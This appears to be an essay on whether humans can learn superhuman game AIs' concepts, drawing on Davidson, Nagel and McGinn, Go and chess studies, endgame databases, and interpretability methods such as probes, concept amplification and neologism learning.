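A concept is **unlearnable in a lifetime** if someone who worked on it for decades, with the best teaching available, would still not understand it. Better teaching can make such a concept learnable. An idea that took mathematicians two centuries to find may take a student an afternoon to learn once someone finds a good way to explain it.

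A concept may be unlearnable even with notes and computers, though it matters what the tools do. With enough paper, a person could work out by hand what AlphaZero's network computes for a chess position. Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the 64 squares. Each activation depends on the 256 activations for its own square and for each of up to eight neighbouring squares in the previous layer, so computing it takes about 2,300 multiplications. That makes roughly 38 million multiplications for the layer and, with about forty such layers, 1.5 billion for the position. At one per second, without sleep, this would take nearly 50 years, and the person would understand chess no better afterwards. Tools help with learning only if the person comes to see something in new positions that they didn't see before.

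A concept is unlearnable **in principle** if no amount of time, teaching or equipment would let a human learn it. Only such a concept is fully alien. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that people can understand machines if they have enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools.

The limit also has to come from the learner. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but a cleverer species in the same place couldn't either. Similarly, nobody knows how a perfectly played game of chess would end, but AlphaZero hasn't worked it out either, so this isn't evidence that it has a concept humans can't learn.

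### Davidson on concepts that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) argued against the view that different peoples or periods might have sets of concepts so different that they cannot be translated into each other. He links having concepts to having a language, so a radically foreign set of concepts would belong to a language we could not translate.

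Davidson considers a quick argument that nothing could justify believing that a creature speaks a language we can't translate. Any evidence that its noises can't be interpreted is also evidence that they aren't speech. He thinks this is true but refuses to assume it, because that would settle the question without argument. Instead, he looks for a way to recognise a set of concepts that doesn't depend on translation.

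Concepts may organise the world, as someone organises a closet by arranging the things in it. An outsider could then make sense of a foreign way of organising the world only if they already recognised many of the same things. Concepts may instead fit the evidence. A theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so a foreign set of concepts would be one that is "largely true but not translatable".

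Davidson argues that this description is no use as a test. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's view that a satisfactory account of truth for a language must yield a statement for each of its sentences, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence. If there is no better way to understand truth in a foreign language, an interpreter can't establish that its speakers are mostly right and then discover that their language can't be translated.

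Davidson then turns to languages that people can translate in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and a companion admires the "yawl" (both are two-masted sailing boats). The companion may have mistaken the boat, or may use the word differently, which is more likely if the view was good. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts must assume that the speaker is right about most things to begin interpreting them. The interpreter can recognize disagreement only if the two agree widely, and no evidence can force the interpreter to attribute a difference to the speaker's concepts instead of their beliefs. Davidson concludes that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own.

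Davidson argues that if it makes no sense to say that two sets of concepts differ, it also makes no sense to say that they are the same. He therefore doesn't conclude that everyone shares the same concepts, and his argument doesn't support the view that people can understand everything.

Davidson's argument is also a weaker objection to alien chess concepts than it first appears. He accepts that one language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and that speakers can say so clearly when the failure of translation is local and both languages refer to the same objects. AlphaZero and its opponents share a board, pieces, rules and results, and many familiar human concepts can be read from its activations. A few concepts with no human counterpart would therefore be a local failure.

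People may be able to learn concepts they can't translate. Children learn their first language without another to translate it into, and adults can pick up a foreign word with no equivalent by hearing others use it. Teaching by prototypes relies on the same ability. Even if nobody could express some of AlphaZero's concepts in existing chess vocabulary, a grandmaster might still be able to learn them.

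### Deutsch and explanatory optimism

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human explanation is universal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the idea by analogy with computers. Some very simple computers can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so a better machine may be faster or larger but can't compute anything the simple one can't. If minds work the same way, any mind past a certain threshold can understand whatever any other mind of its class understands. A superhuman program would then have an advantage only in speed and memory, which people could make up for with patience and equipment.

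Ayonrinde and Jaburi state two principles about intelligences that have what they call implicit explanatory knowledge and belong to a certain "explanatory complexity class". The Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand whatever matters to how such an intelligence behaves, and the Weak Principle holds that they can understand most of it. "Implicit explanatory knowledge" seems to mean internal structure that captures why the right answers are right, which a network that had merely memorised its answers would lack. The complexity class would group minds by how hard they are to explain, much as computer scientists group problems by how much computation they require.

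They acknowledge that they offer no arguments for either principle. They also leave it to others to define the class, and the claim depends on that definition. If the class consists of minds that people can understand, the strong principle is true by definition and therefore uninformative. If it contains every network that anyone might train, the principle is bold, and the main reason to believe it is the analogy with computers.

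The analogy is weakest on the question of learning, because universality in computing concerns outputs. A person who spent 50 years doing AlphaZero's 1.5 billion multiplications by hand would be acting as a universal computer, but would learn nothing about chess. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves tie understanding to compression. An explanation has to be shorter than what it explains, in a way that helps a person understand. A zip file is shorter than the original, but a person would learn little by reading it. They argue that a network that copes with unfamiliar inputs has found regularities, so some compression should be possible. It may still not be enough, since a description a thousand times shorter than AlphaZero's multiplications would have 1.5 million steps.

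### Nagel, McGinn and Fodor on limited minds

Thomas Nagel takes the other side in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) describes his target as the thesis that whatever exists must be something people could conceive. Nagel imagines people who permanently have a mental age of nine. Some truths would always be beyond them but would still be true. There could also be beings as far above ordinary adults as adults are above these people, and they might grasp truths that no ordinary adult could. Giving someone much greater mental powers wouldn't refute this, because that person would no longer have an ordinary human mind.

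Nagel counts Davidson among those who accept the thesis. Edward objects that Nagel explains only why it is natural to reject the thesis. Nagel doesn't discuss Davidson's reason for accepting it, which Davidson took from Tarski.

The objection is fair, but Nagel's example still suggests an answer to Davidson. The permanent nine-year-olds would have good evidence that adults know things the children can't follow, because adults predict eclipses and build bridges that stay up. The children could conclude this without translating what engineers say about bridges, though their understanding of adults on other subjects would help.

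Someone who agrees with Deutsch can reply that the only threshold lies between Nagel's nine-year-olds and ordinary adults. Nagel's argument depends on a similar gap between ordinary adults and superior beings, but nobody has met such beings. AlphaZero is at best a narrow substitute for them, since it is superior only at board games.

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn defined a type of mind as *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn also describes a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought human ideas were. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, so if it noticed that the behaviour of matter needs explaining, it would stay puzzled for ever.

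McGinn argues that human concept-forming must follow some principles, and that nothing guarantees those principles let people solve every problem they can pose. He credits similar views to the linguist Noam Chomsky and to Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor calls this condition "epistemic boundedness". McGinn distinguishes closure for some minds from closure for every possible mind. Alien concepts would be closed only to some minds, since AlphaZero has them.

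His main example is consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people can't grasp that property. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. The senses show the brain as an object in space, and inference from this leads only to more properties of the same general sort.

Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People may be unable to produce a true theory, or they may have one but be unable to grasp it intuitively. Physicists have equations that describe a particle in two places at once, although perhaps nobody intuitively grasps how that can be. They say McGinn's arguments concern only intuitive grasp, so people might one day have the correct theory of consciousness and still find it baffling. They grant that this doesn't show that the human mind can understand everything. Arias Domínguez (2019),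 in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn's thesis is an intuition rather than a proper argument, as McGinn himself acknowledges, and that it disregards the disciplines whose limits it sets.

Vlerick and Boudry's distinction between representing a concept and grasping it intuitively is less reassuring in chess. Anyone with a concept vector and a computer can calculate exactly how strongly a position exhibits the concept, so in a limited sense people can already represent every concept that Schut and colleagues extracted. But this calculation doesn't help a player during a game, and human learnability depends much more on the intuitive grasp that Vlerick and Boudry set aside.

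McGinn argues that people can't explain consciousness because introspection and the senses give them the wrong sort of material. This argument doesn't carry over to chess, where both players can see the whole position. If some chess concept is beyond people, the cause must be in how they form concepts from what they see. McGinn's only reason to expect such a limit is his general point that no mind is guaranteed to be able to form every concept.

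### Concept or mechanism

Davidson's argument works because nobody can judge whether sentences in a foreign language are true before starting to translate them. Success at chess can be measured without translating anything inside the network, because both sides share the rules that define a win. If AlphaZero loses more games when researchers remove a particular direction from its activations than when they remove a random one, they will have shown that the direction matters without knowing what it stands for. It is therefore easy to recognise a player who is "successful but not translatable", even if we cannot easily recognise a speaker who is "largely true but not translatable".

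A follower of Davidson could reply that this shows only a mechanism. Davidson thought that having concepts involves having a language and holding sentences true, and AlphaZero does neither. Clipping a bird's wings makes it fly badly, but a wing isn't a concept of lift. Likewise, a direction might matter because it keeps the numbers in a later layer within a workable range. Removing it would make AlphaZero lose games, but the direction would contain nothing about chess for anyone to learn.

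Machine teachability gives some protection against mistakes of this kind. A student that improves on unseen positions after imitating the teacher's moves has presumably learned something about chess, not just a quirk of the teacher's arithmetic. But it hasn't necessarily acquired a concept by stricter standards such as Harding's conditions, which require information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Removing a direction tests only use. To test the other two, researchers need to know which positions have the property that the direction represents. They can tell by looking at the board for a human concept such as having both bishops, but not for an alien concept. If they defined the property as whatever gives a high score on the direction, AlphaZero could never misrepresent it.

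Game results offer a way around this. In many positions, researchers could compare the moves AlphaZero picks with and without the direction, then have strong programs play out games from both. Where the direction leads to the worse move, AlphaZero has made a mistake by a standard outside itself. If the direction mostly leads to better moves but sometimes to worse ones, it plausibly represents something like "positions in which this kind of move works", and can misrepresent a position as one of them. People could learn this without knowing what the positions have in common.

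That seems enough to call it a concept, at least in the sense that matters for AlphaZero. One could still reserve the word for ideas people can learn, but then "no concept is beyond human learning" would be true by definition, and Davidson himself declined to settle the matter that way. Even under that definition, AlphaZero might win because of internal states that nobody could learn from.

### Too large, or foreign in kind

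Edward's own example against Nagel comes from chess. A player resigns, and a child who knows the rules asks why. The players explain that one of them could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board. The child can't follow, and tests suggest the child never will except in fairly simple cases. Yet the child has every concept the explanation requires, such as king and move. So a truth may be expressible in someone's own language and still be beyond their understanding. Edward uses this to defend Davidson, who could accept that superior beings know things people will never understand, provided human language could express them.

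The child's obstacle is the number of lines. If the losing side has three possible replies each time, a mate in four contains 27 lines (3 × 3 × 3). Writing them down helps, because the child might then check them one at a time and confirm that each ends in checkmate, without ever seeing them as a single idea. It's debatable whether this counts as understanding.

McGinn describes an obstacle other than complexity. Someone born blind can't grasp the concept of seeing red, and people can't conceive of a bat's experience when it navigates by echo, though he points out that such experiences are simple. He adds that the limit he sees on explaining consciousness would remain even if people's general intelligence increased greatly. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, Fodor says that on McGinn's view people are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart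 in the wrong way", and remarks that the two may amount to the same thing.

In chess, the terms a beginner knows are nearly enough to define AlphaZero's concepts. Everything its network computes depends on which pieces stand on which squares, along with a few facts about the game so far. The network's 1.5 billion multiplications therefore amount to a definition of its concepts in terms of pieces, squares and numbers. The definition may be extremely long, but none of the concepts is inexpressible in the way that a bat's experience may be.

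The length of a definition depends on the vocabulary, however. In base ten, no single digit shows whether a number is divisible by seven, but in base seven every multiple of seven ends in 0 (343 becomes 1000). Similarly, a concept might be a single direction in AlphaZero's activations but take a thousand pages to describe in terms of bishops, space and king safety. This is probably the strongest sense in which a chess concept can be "foreign in kind."

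People can learn base seven in a few minutes, so an unfamiliar vocabulary is not a barrier in itself. Much depends on how many new concepts a player would need to learn. If one of AlphaZero's concepts depends on ten others that people lack, a good course could teach them one after another. But if it depends on five thousand, a player who mastered one a week would need about 96 years.

Notes and computers can store a long list of features, but a player also has to use it. Suppose a concept consists of 300 familiar features that a player must weigh together, and each takes a second to check. Checking them all would take five minutes per position, but a player with two hours for 40 moves has an average of three minutes per move. The player could use the concept in postal chess but not in a tournament, unless they learned through practice to take in many features at once.

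The strong principle of optimism may be true of chess, given unlimited time, and still imply little about what any grandmaster could learn in a lifetime. The exclusion argument does not require any concept to be unlearnable in principle. If a concept would take a gifted player two hundred years to learn, no experiment will find someone who has learned it, so a learnability test will exclude it.

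## What experts have and have not learned from stronger machines

The grandmasters spent an hour with AlphaZero's lines, too little time to show how much people can learn from a stronger machine. Professional Go players have had years to learn from such machines, and there are records of their games from long before the machines arrived.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the winning chances after each of the two moves. The score for the professional's move is

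decision quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move),

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo gives its own move a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the player scores 97. This is a fairer measure than the one in the grandmaster study, because a player who picks a different move of nearly equal strength loses almost nothing.

The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. The estimates account for differences between individual players, so the arrival of a more talented generation doesn't explain the rise. Shin and colleagues studied the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player. Measured by its effect on the chance of winning, a typical move was about 0.6 percentage points better after the change.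 Over 30 moves, that adds up to about 18 points against an opponent who had not improved.

They also examined whether players had begun to try new things. In each game they found the first move that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection. After 2016 this move came earlier, although it should have come later as the record of past games grew. These new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived, and only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

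Shin and colleagues suggest that greater novelty may help to explain why play improved, but by their own figures its direct contribution was small. Each game has one new move, about one in 60 of the moves studied. The new moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, so the new moves account for about 3% of the total gain. Novelty could also have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that the player understood better than the opponent did, but the regression doesn't test for that.

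Shin and colleagues present several kinds of evidence that the players' gain did not come only from memorising the machines' moves. If it had, we could learn little from it about concepts.

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would run out. These replies had improved too.
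- By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They added 600,000 moves of computer play to the record, as though the games came from just before 2016. Human play after 2016 still looked more novel than before.

These tests are convincing evidence against the idea that professionals recite whole openings, but weaker evidence against a more realistic kind of memorisation. Go players learn *joseki*, standard sequences for one corner of the board, and a joseki can appear in a game whose full sequence of moves is unique. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an account that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, gave in an interview. He says that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered human joseki during its 40 days of training, then dropped some of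 them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and use.

A player who memorised the new joseki would play better at move 30 even in a game nobody had played before. A move that differs from KataGo's choice may be KataGo's second choice or another program's first choice rather than the player's own idea. 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a small part of what professionals could have seen while studying at home.

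Players can't memorise everything they need, though, because they have to choose a joseki that suits the rest of the board. They probably learned new patterns along with some sense of when the patterns work. That sense is closer to a concept, but nobody has measured how large a part of their learning it is.

The gain seems limited to the early part of the game. Shin and colleagues report a rise for moves 1 to 50 but not for moves 51 to 60. They did not study later moves, because people seemed to learn from AI mainly in the early stages. A professional game often lasts more than 200 moves. The evidence of learning comes from the stage where similar positions recur and players can prepare at home.

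Chess experts have had superhuman programs for decades and remain far behind them. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports a series of online blitz games between Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, and a version of Leela Chess Zero tuned to start without one of its knights. The program won 14–2, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 340 points even with the missing knight. But the gap doesn't measure how many concepts people have failed to learn, because blitz gives a person very little time to calculate, and the program needs very little.

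### A perfect player that gives no reasons

An endgame database is a chess machine that plays perfectly in every position with a particular handful of pieces. For each position, it lists the best moves and the number of moves to the end of the game, but not why those moves are best.

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed a database for king and two bishops against king and knight, at the suggestion of the endgame specialist John Roycroft. Chess books had treated this ending as a draw in general, partly because of a defensive formation that Kling and Horwitz described in 1851. The database showed that the bishops can win from all but a few of some 250 million positions.

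Roycroft then tried to learn the ending himself. In an account attached to Michie and Hayes-Michie's 1988 report, he describes himself as a strong player but not a master. He had already learned to win with a rook against a knight, and he played every move perfectly in a test against a database. He chose the two-bishop ending because he thought it was too complex for an unaided specialist to master. He was tested on it before and after he had unlimited access to the database. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he could not master the whole ending but achieved "at least partial mastery".

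Roycroft's description of one long winning line, which he divided into five phases, suggests that the difficulty was in the fourth. First White frees a trapped piece, and then Black retreats into the old defensive formation. White next breaks up the formation by reaching one of only four known positions that force the black king out. The fourth phase takes more than 20 moves, is in no textbook, and shows at times "excruciating slowness and mystery". In the last phase Black loses the knight. Roycroft could state a purpose for each of the other phases, but he could say little more about the fourth than that Black struggles for freedom and eventually fails.

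Michie and Hayes-Michie next chose an ending they considered even harder, queen against two bishops. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters a 71-move win, the longest the ending requires, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. One saw no particular phases. Another divided the win into stages of 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third put the breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60.

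This third master recognised every manoeuvre they noted, but said the line might contain others they had missed because those were unknown. They found no pattern in the order of the manoeuvres and suspected there was none. They thought people invent phases to translate the play for other people, and asked of these phases, "but are they really there?"

If the suspicion is right, there is no concept in this win to understand, alien or otherwise. A table can store an answer for every position without the answers having anything in common. AlphaZero's network can't store every chess position separately, so it has to rely on regularities, which gives a human pupil more to find.

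A single line is also a poor lesson, and the third master thought that more examples would have helped. John Nunn, a grandmaster among the 13, published three books between 1992 and 1995 that analysed more than 20 such databases for human readers. With enough work, an expert can therefore turn some of a database's contents into lessons.

The third master thought the most important lesson was that the queen wins unless Black reaches one known defensive position. A player who knows this will try to win where they might previously have accepted a draw. They need only a procedure that works, even if it isn't the shortest win. By this standard, a person can learn a good deal from a machine without matching its moves.

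Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted to build programs that would find concepts in such databases and teach them to experts, even where people could not form adequate concepts unaided. By the end of 1988 they had got as far as simple cases. They gave CIGOL, a program from their laboratory, two positions that were illegal because the kings stood next to each other. CIGOL invented a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and asked the user for a name. The user typed "adjacent". Users could also reject an invented relation they did not find useful, so they would probably have rejected a concept that no person could recognise.

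### Explanations that made people worse

People who fail to learn from a database might have succeeded with an explanation. But *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in a much simpler game, an explanation can also do harm.

The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning lines are the same as in the original game but harder to see. A learning program called MIPlain worked out logical rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into short texts with pictures. The texts are faithful explanations of the program's play because they come from the rules it uses.

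Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and then answered 15 more questions, which were rotated or reflected versions of the first set. Everyone saw the correct answers during training, but only half saw the explanations. The main comparison used 58 people recruited online whose scores on the first set were close to average, with 29 in each group.

| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
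|---|---|
| Win in one move | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Better than learning without them (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The rule for winning in three is to make a single threat, which the opponent has to block, and then make two threats at once. Plenty of people can do this in noughts and crosses, so the concept was learnable, but an accurate explanation of it still made these participants play worse. Researchers who saw only this result, without knowing which game it was, might have concluded that the concept was too hard for people.

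Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation should help only if it is simple enough to learn and also saves the learner effort when they use it. They measure simplicity by the number of possible rule sets that a learner would have to search:

B = mⁿ p^((1+j)n),

where n is the number of clauses in the rule set, m the number of templates for a clause, p the number of basic ideas available, and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. With m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2 there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for each clause. Four clauses give about a million possible rule sets. The rule for winning in three has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion.

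The window fits the results, but the researchers set its limit using the same experiment. They looked at how many parts of the rules participants could describe, and set the limit at two clauses for the online group and four for a group of students. A limit chosen this way is almost certain to separate the explanations that helped from those that did harm. The evidence is also weak, because three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and the student comparison had two people in one group and seven in the other.

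Participants wrote 86 answers about positions that they could win in three moves, and none described the strategy well. Yet 48% to 74% of the moves they were describing were correct, depending on the group. Some participants could evidently use an idea, or part of one, that they couldn't state. A test that required a good verbal explanation would have counted every participant as a failure.

Verbal explanations are harder to obtain from a neural network, because it has no written rules to translate. A language model could be trained to play and to explain its moves, but its explanations might be plausible chess commentary that has little to do with how it chose the moves. Such commentary could still teach people to play better. The master who studied the queen ending expected teachers to devise patterns, "real or imaginary", and an imaginary pattern can be useful. But it would not help confirm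 that people had learned the machine's own concept.

### Alien layers or poor probes

When researchers fail to find human concepts in a network, their tools may similarly be at fault. Lomasov and colleagues could read six human concepts much better from the early layers of their chess network than from the deep ones, and they took this as a sign of alien representations. But their probes may have missed what was in the deep layers, or done well on the early layers for an uninteresting reason.

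They used three kinds of probe. Two of them, the sparse vectors and a logistic regression (a standard method for sorting things into two classes), used the activations at one token, a single unit of the network's input. The third, a small neural network, used all 79 tokens. It can reproduce any logistic regression by ignoring the other 78 tokens and passing the activations through unchanged, so with good training it should do at least as well. But on ordinary chess positions it scored only 57–67%, compared with 71–82% for logistic regression and 77–86% for the sparse vectors.

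So the neural probe missed information that was there. It may have had too few examples, or the training may have penalised large weights too heavily. Scores of 50–65% in the deep layers are in the same range, so they don't show that the information is absent. But the simpler probes also did worse in deeper layers, so the neural probe's problems can't explain the whole decline.

The early-layer scores may be inflated. The simpler probes read the token used to estimate the probability of the network's chosen move. In the early layers, that token's activations probably carry a lot of information about which move it is, and for a concept such as "advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn", knowing the move is nearly enough to tell whether the concept applies. Four of the six concepts involve a particular kind of piece, three of them pawn moves and the fourth knight outposts. The sparse vectors scored 83–86%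 on those four and 77–78% on the other two, control of the centre and open lines. The other two probes show the same split.

This pattern comes from only six concepts, but we would expect it if the probes were partly detecting the move itself. Accuracy would then fall with depth as the network replaced the move's identity with an estimate of how good it is. That would be ordinary processing and no reason to call the deep layers alien.

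The labels are a smaller problem. The positions come from a test suite sorted by theme, and a position filed under knight outposts may also involve a fight for the centre. Such overlaps would lower the scores at every layer, so by themselves they can't explain why scores fall from early layers to deep ones.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. They report that recognition of the concepts fell by 10–20%, and they interpret this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their table, however, probes trained on ordinary chess and tested on Chess960 did worse by 1 to 12 percentage points, with an average of about 8. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, but they had only 240 positions to learn from, 40 for each concept, and each token has 1,024 activations. The lack of data could explain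 these poor results even if the network represents the two games in the same way.

Lomasov and colleagues don't report testing whether the network uses the directions they found. They also don't report training probes on shuffled labels, which would show how accurate the method can appear when the labels carry no information.

### Not yet learned, or not learnable

Although the professionals studied one another's games full-time for decades, their opening moves hardly improved between 1950 and 2016. Once they had better teachers, their openings improved within a few years. A plateau is therefore only weak evidence that people can't learn something, unless it persists when the teaching changes.

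A failure after a single explanation also doesn't show that people can't learn a concept. Ai and colleagues suggest dividing a difficult strategy into smaller goals and teaching those first. For example, someone who already sees a double threat as one idea has much less to learn about winning in three moves. If pupils succeed after such a course, they had failed earlier only because they had not learned the concept yet. Roycroft's partial success with the two bishops probably doesn't show a limit on what people can learn either, because he was one person working with a database that gave no reasons.

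A real limit should leave a different pattern. Pupils would master each part of a concept but still fail to use the whole, and they would fail in much the same way under several kinds of teaching. Researchers could also predict the failures from something measured in advance, such as the number of features a player must weigh at once. The cognitive window is an early attempt at such a measure. It would provide evidence about the learners, and not just the lessons, if researchers set its limit using one set of concepts and it then predicted which concepts in a new set people would fail to learn.

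Even this would not be proof, because people can learn to treat several ideas as one, and a new way of grouping them could change the limit. Ai and colleagues say it is still an open question how to examine whether something cannot be explained.

Researchers would also need evidence that there was something to learn. The masters who could not agree on the phases of the queen ending may have been looking for a structure that does not exist. If a concept passed the machine teachability test but people kept failing to learn it, however well it was taught, a meaningless vector would be a less likely explanation.

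## Tests that need no human learner, and a study that would separate the views

When people keep failing to learn a concept, either it is too hard for them or the vector never represented anything. Evidence about the vector that doesn't depend on a human learner would make these cases easier to tell apart. The most direct way to get this evidence is to change the network's activations and see how its choice of moves changes.

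### Turning a concept up

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues call this concept amplification. They wanted to know whether AlphaZero uses a concept to choose moves. They took the activations z at one layer for a position and replaced them with

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v.

Here v is the concept vector, ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, and α (between 0 and 1) and β set the size of the change. The fraction rescales v to the length of z, so the formula mixes the concept into the original activations in a fixed proportion. The rest of the network then computes move probabilities from z̃.

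The dose was small, since β = 0.01 worked best overall. Suppose a layer has only two activations, z = (3, 4), and v = (1, 0). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.01, z̃ is (1.525, 2). Both activations are halved, and the concept then adds 0.025 to the first. In a real layer, a sparse vector concentrates the dose on a few entries. If v had fifty equal nonzero entries at layer 19, each would gain nearly a fifth of a typical activation's remaining value.

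Schut and colleagues tried this on the Strategic Test Suite, a set of chess puzzles with listed solutions, grouped into themes of 100 positions each. They counted how often the network's preferred move was a solution, with and without amplifying the theme's vector, and reported the relative change, so going from 60 correct answers to 63 would be a gain of 5%. Amplification could improve the network's score on a theme, and the gains were largest for vectors that had also done best on held-out examples.

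Comparing better and worse vectors helps, because the formula shrinks the activations equally for both. But the better vectors also belong to different themes, whose puzzles may be easier to improve on. Amplifying a random direction by the same amount would be a cleaner control. A network might also react to a change in its activations that its own computation never produces in a real game, so researchers should also remove the direction and see whether the network plays worse.

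The themes were all human ones, and nobody can list solutions for a concept that people lack. AlphaZero's search could provide a substitute. Researchers would take prototype positions that were not used to find the vector and record the move that the full search selects in each. If amplifying the vector makes the network choose those moves more often without search, but has no such effect on random positions, the vector influences play as a concept should.

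An alien concept could pass this test as easily as a familiar one, so the test avoids the main weakness of human learnability. But passing it doesn't show whether a concept is new, because familiar human themes pass too.

### Students that start from human play

A concept that the student network learned easily might depend on a quirk of the design that the network shared with AlphaZero. Researchers could check by teaching the same prototypes to a different kind of network, such as the transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied. If both networks learn the concept, it is more likely to be a fact about chess than a quirk of one design.

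A student that stands in for people should also start with what people know. Maia, a family of chess networks, comes close. Its developers trained it on millions of online games to predict the move that a person of a given rating would make, so it reproduces many human mistakes. The original versions imitate amateurs. To stand in for the players in the AlphaZero study, a network would have to learn from grandmaster games, which are far scarcer.

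A network trained to imitate human players could also improve on the novelty score, which may count a concept as human when AlphaZero detects it in a human game but the players missed it. Researchers could test whether a linear probe can detect the concept in the imitating network's activations. If it can, the concept probably influences how people play. Otherwise, human play may lack the concept, or the network may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

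A human-imitating network would share people's starting point but not their way of learning. Schut and colleagues say that teaching an AI agent may be inherently different from teaching people. Such a network would be most useful for deciding which concepts to show to grandmasters first. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest a similar role for language models, as quick and cheap substitutes for people while researchers develop a teaching method. Their eventual aim is still to teach real people.

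### Recognising a concept without using it

Kim and colleagues want language models to teach their users through conversation, keeping track of what each user knows. They propose a prediction test to find out whether a user has learned a machine concept. A function f gives the concept's value c for any input. The user studies the concept, sees a new input and guesses its value ĉ, and researchers count how often ĉ equals c. The concept can be as foreign as "neuron 1383 fires". If nobody can compute f, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring something the concept should help with, such as a chess player's rating.

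For AlphaZero, f is easy to compute because a program can check whether any position is a prototype of v. A grandmaster who had studied some prototypes would sort new positions into prototypes and non-prototypes. Half of the new positions should be prototypes, because if only one in ten were, a player who always answered "no" would score 90%.

This test still needs a person, but it takes much less of their time per position. The grandmasters had two hours for 12 or 16 puzzles. If sorting a position takes a minute, they could sort 120 in the same time. The standard error of a guesser's score would be about 14 percentage points with 12 answers and 5 with 120, so researchers could draw much firmer conclusions about a single concept. The test also compares the player's judgement with the concept vector itself, which the move-matching score never did.

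Recognising a concept takes less understanding than using it. Suppose a concept mostly arises when the centre is blocked and the queens are still on the board. A player could sort positions well by looking for those two features, without any idea of what to play. The same could happen with an alien concept, so sorting well wouldn't show that a person understood it. Researchers could make the test harder by choosing non-prototypes whose pawns and pieces resemble those in the prototypes.

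A player might also find AlphaZero's moves but sort badly, which would suggest that they were using their own idea. A player who does both well has the best claim to have learned AlphaZero's concept.

### Words that only machines share

Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, and her colleagues John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos argued in 2025 that people need new words for machine concepts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested a way of making such words. They added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model from Google. They adjusted only the list of numbers that represents this word inside the model, until requests using the word produced the kind of answer they wanted.

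One new word was meant to make Gemma answer in a single sentence. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. Using the new word closed 98% of that gap. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant, though it had seen no definitions in training. For the single-sentence word, one of the synonyms it gave was "lack". To test this, they replaced the new word with "lack" and asked for "a lack answer". The average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat." The effect was even larger in Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, which had supplied answers for the training but had not learned the new word itself.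 Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. They found others, such as "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering, and "tiny", which led to more wrong answers. Some sensible words didn't work as synonyms. For example, Gemma offered "detailed" as a synonym for the word that meant long answers, but asking for a detailed answer didn't make the answers longer.

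Two networks therefore shared an association that the researchers, at least, did not expect. If one network can learn something from another that people would miss, then a student network's success is weaker evidence that people could learn the same concept. But both models come from Google and may have more in common than two networks chosen at random.

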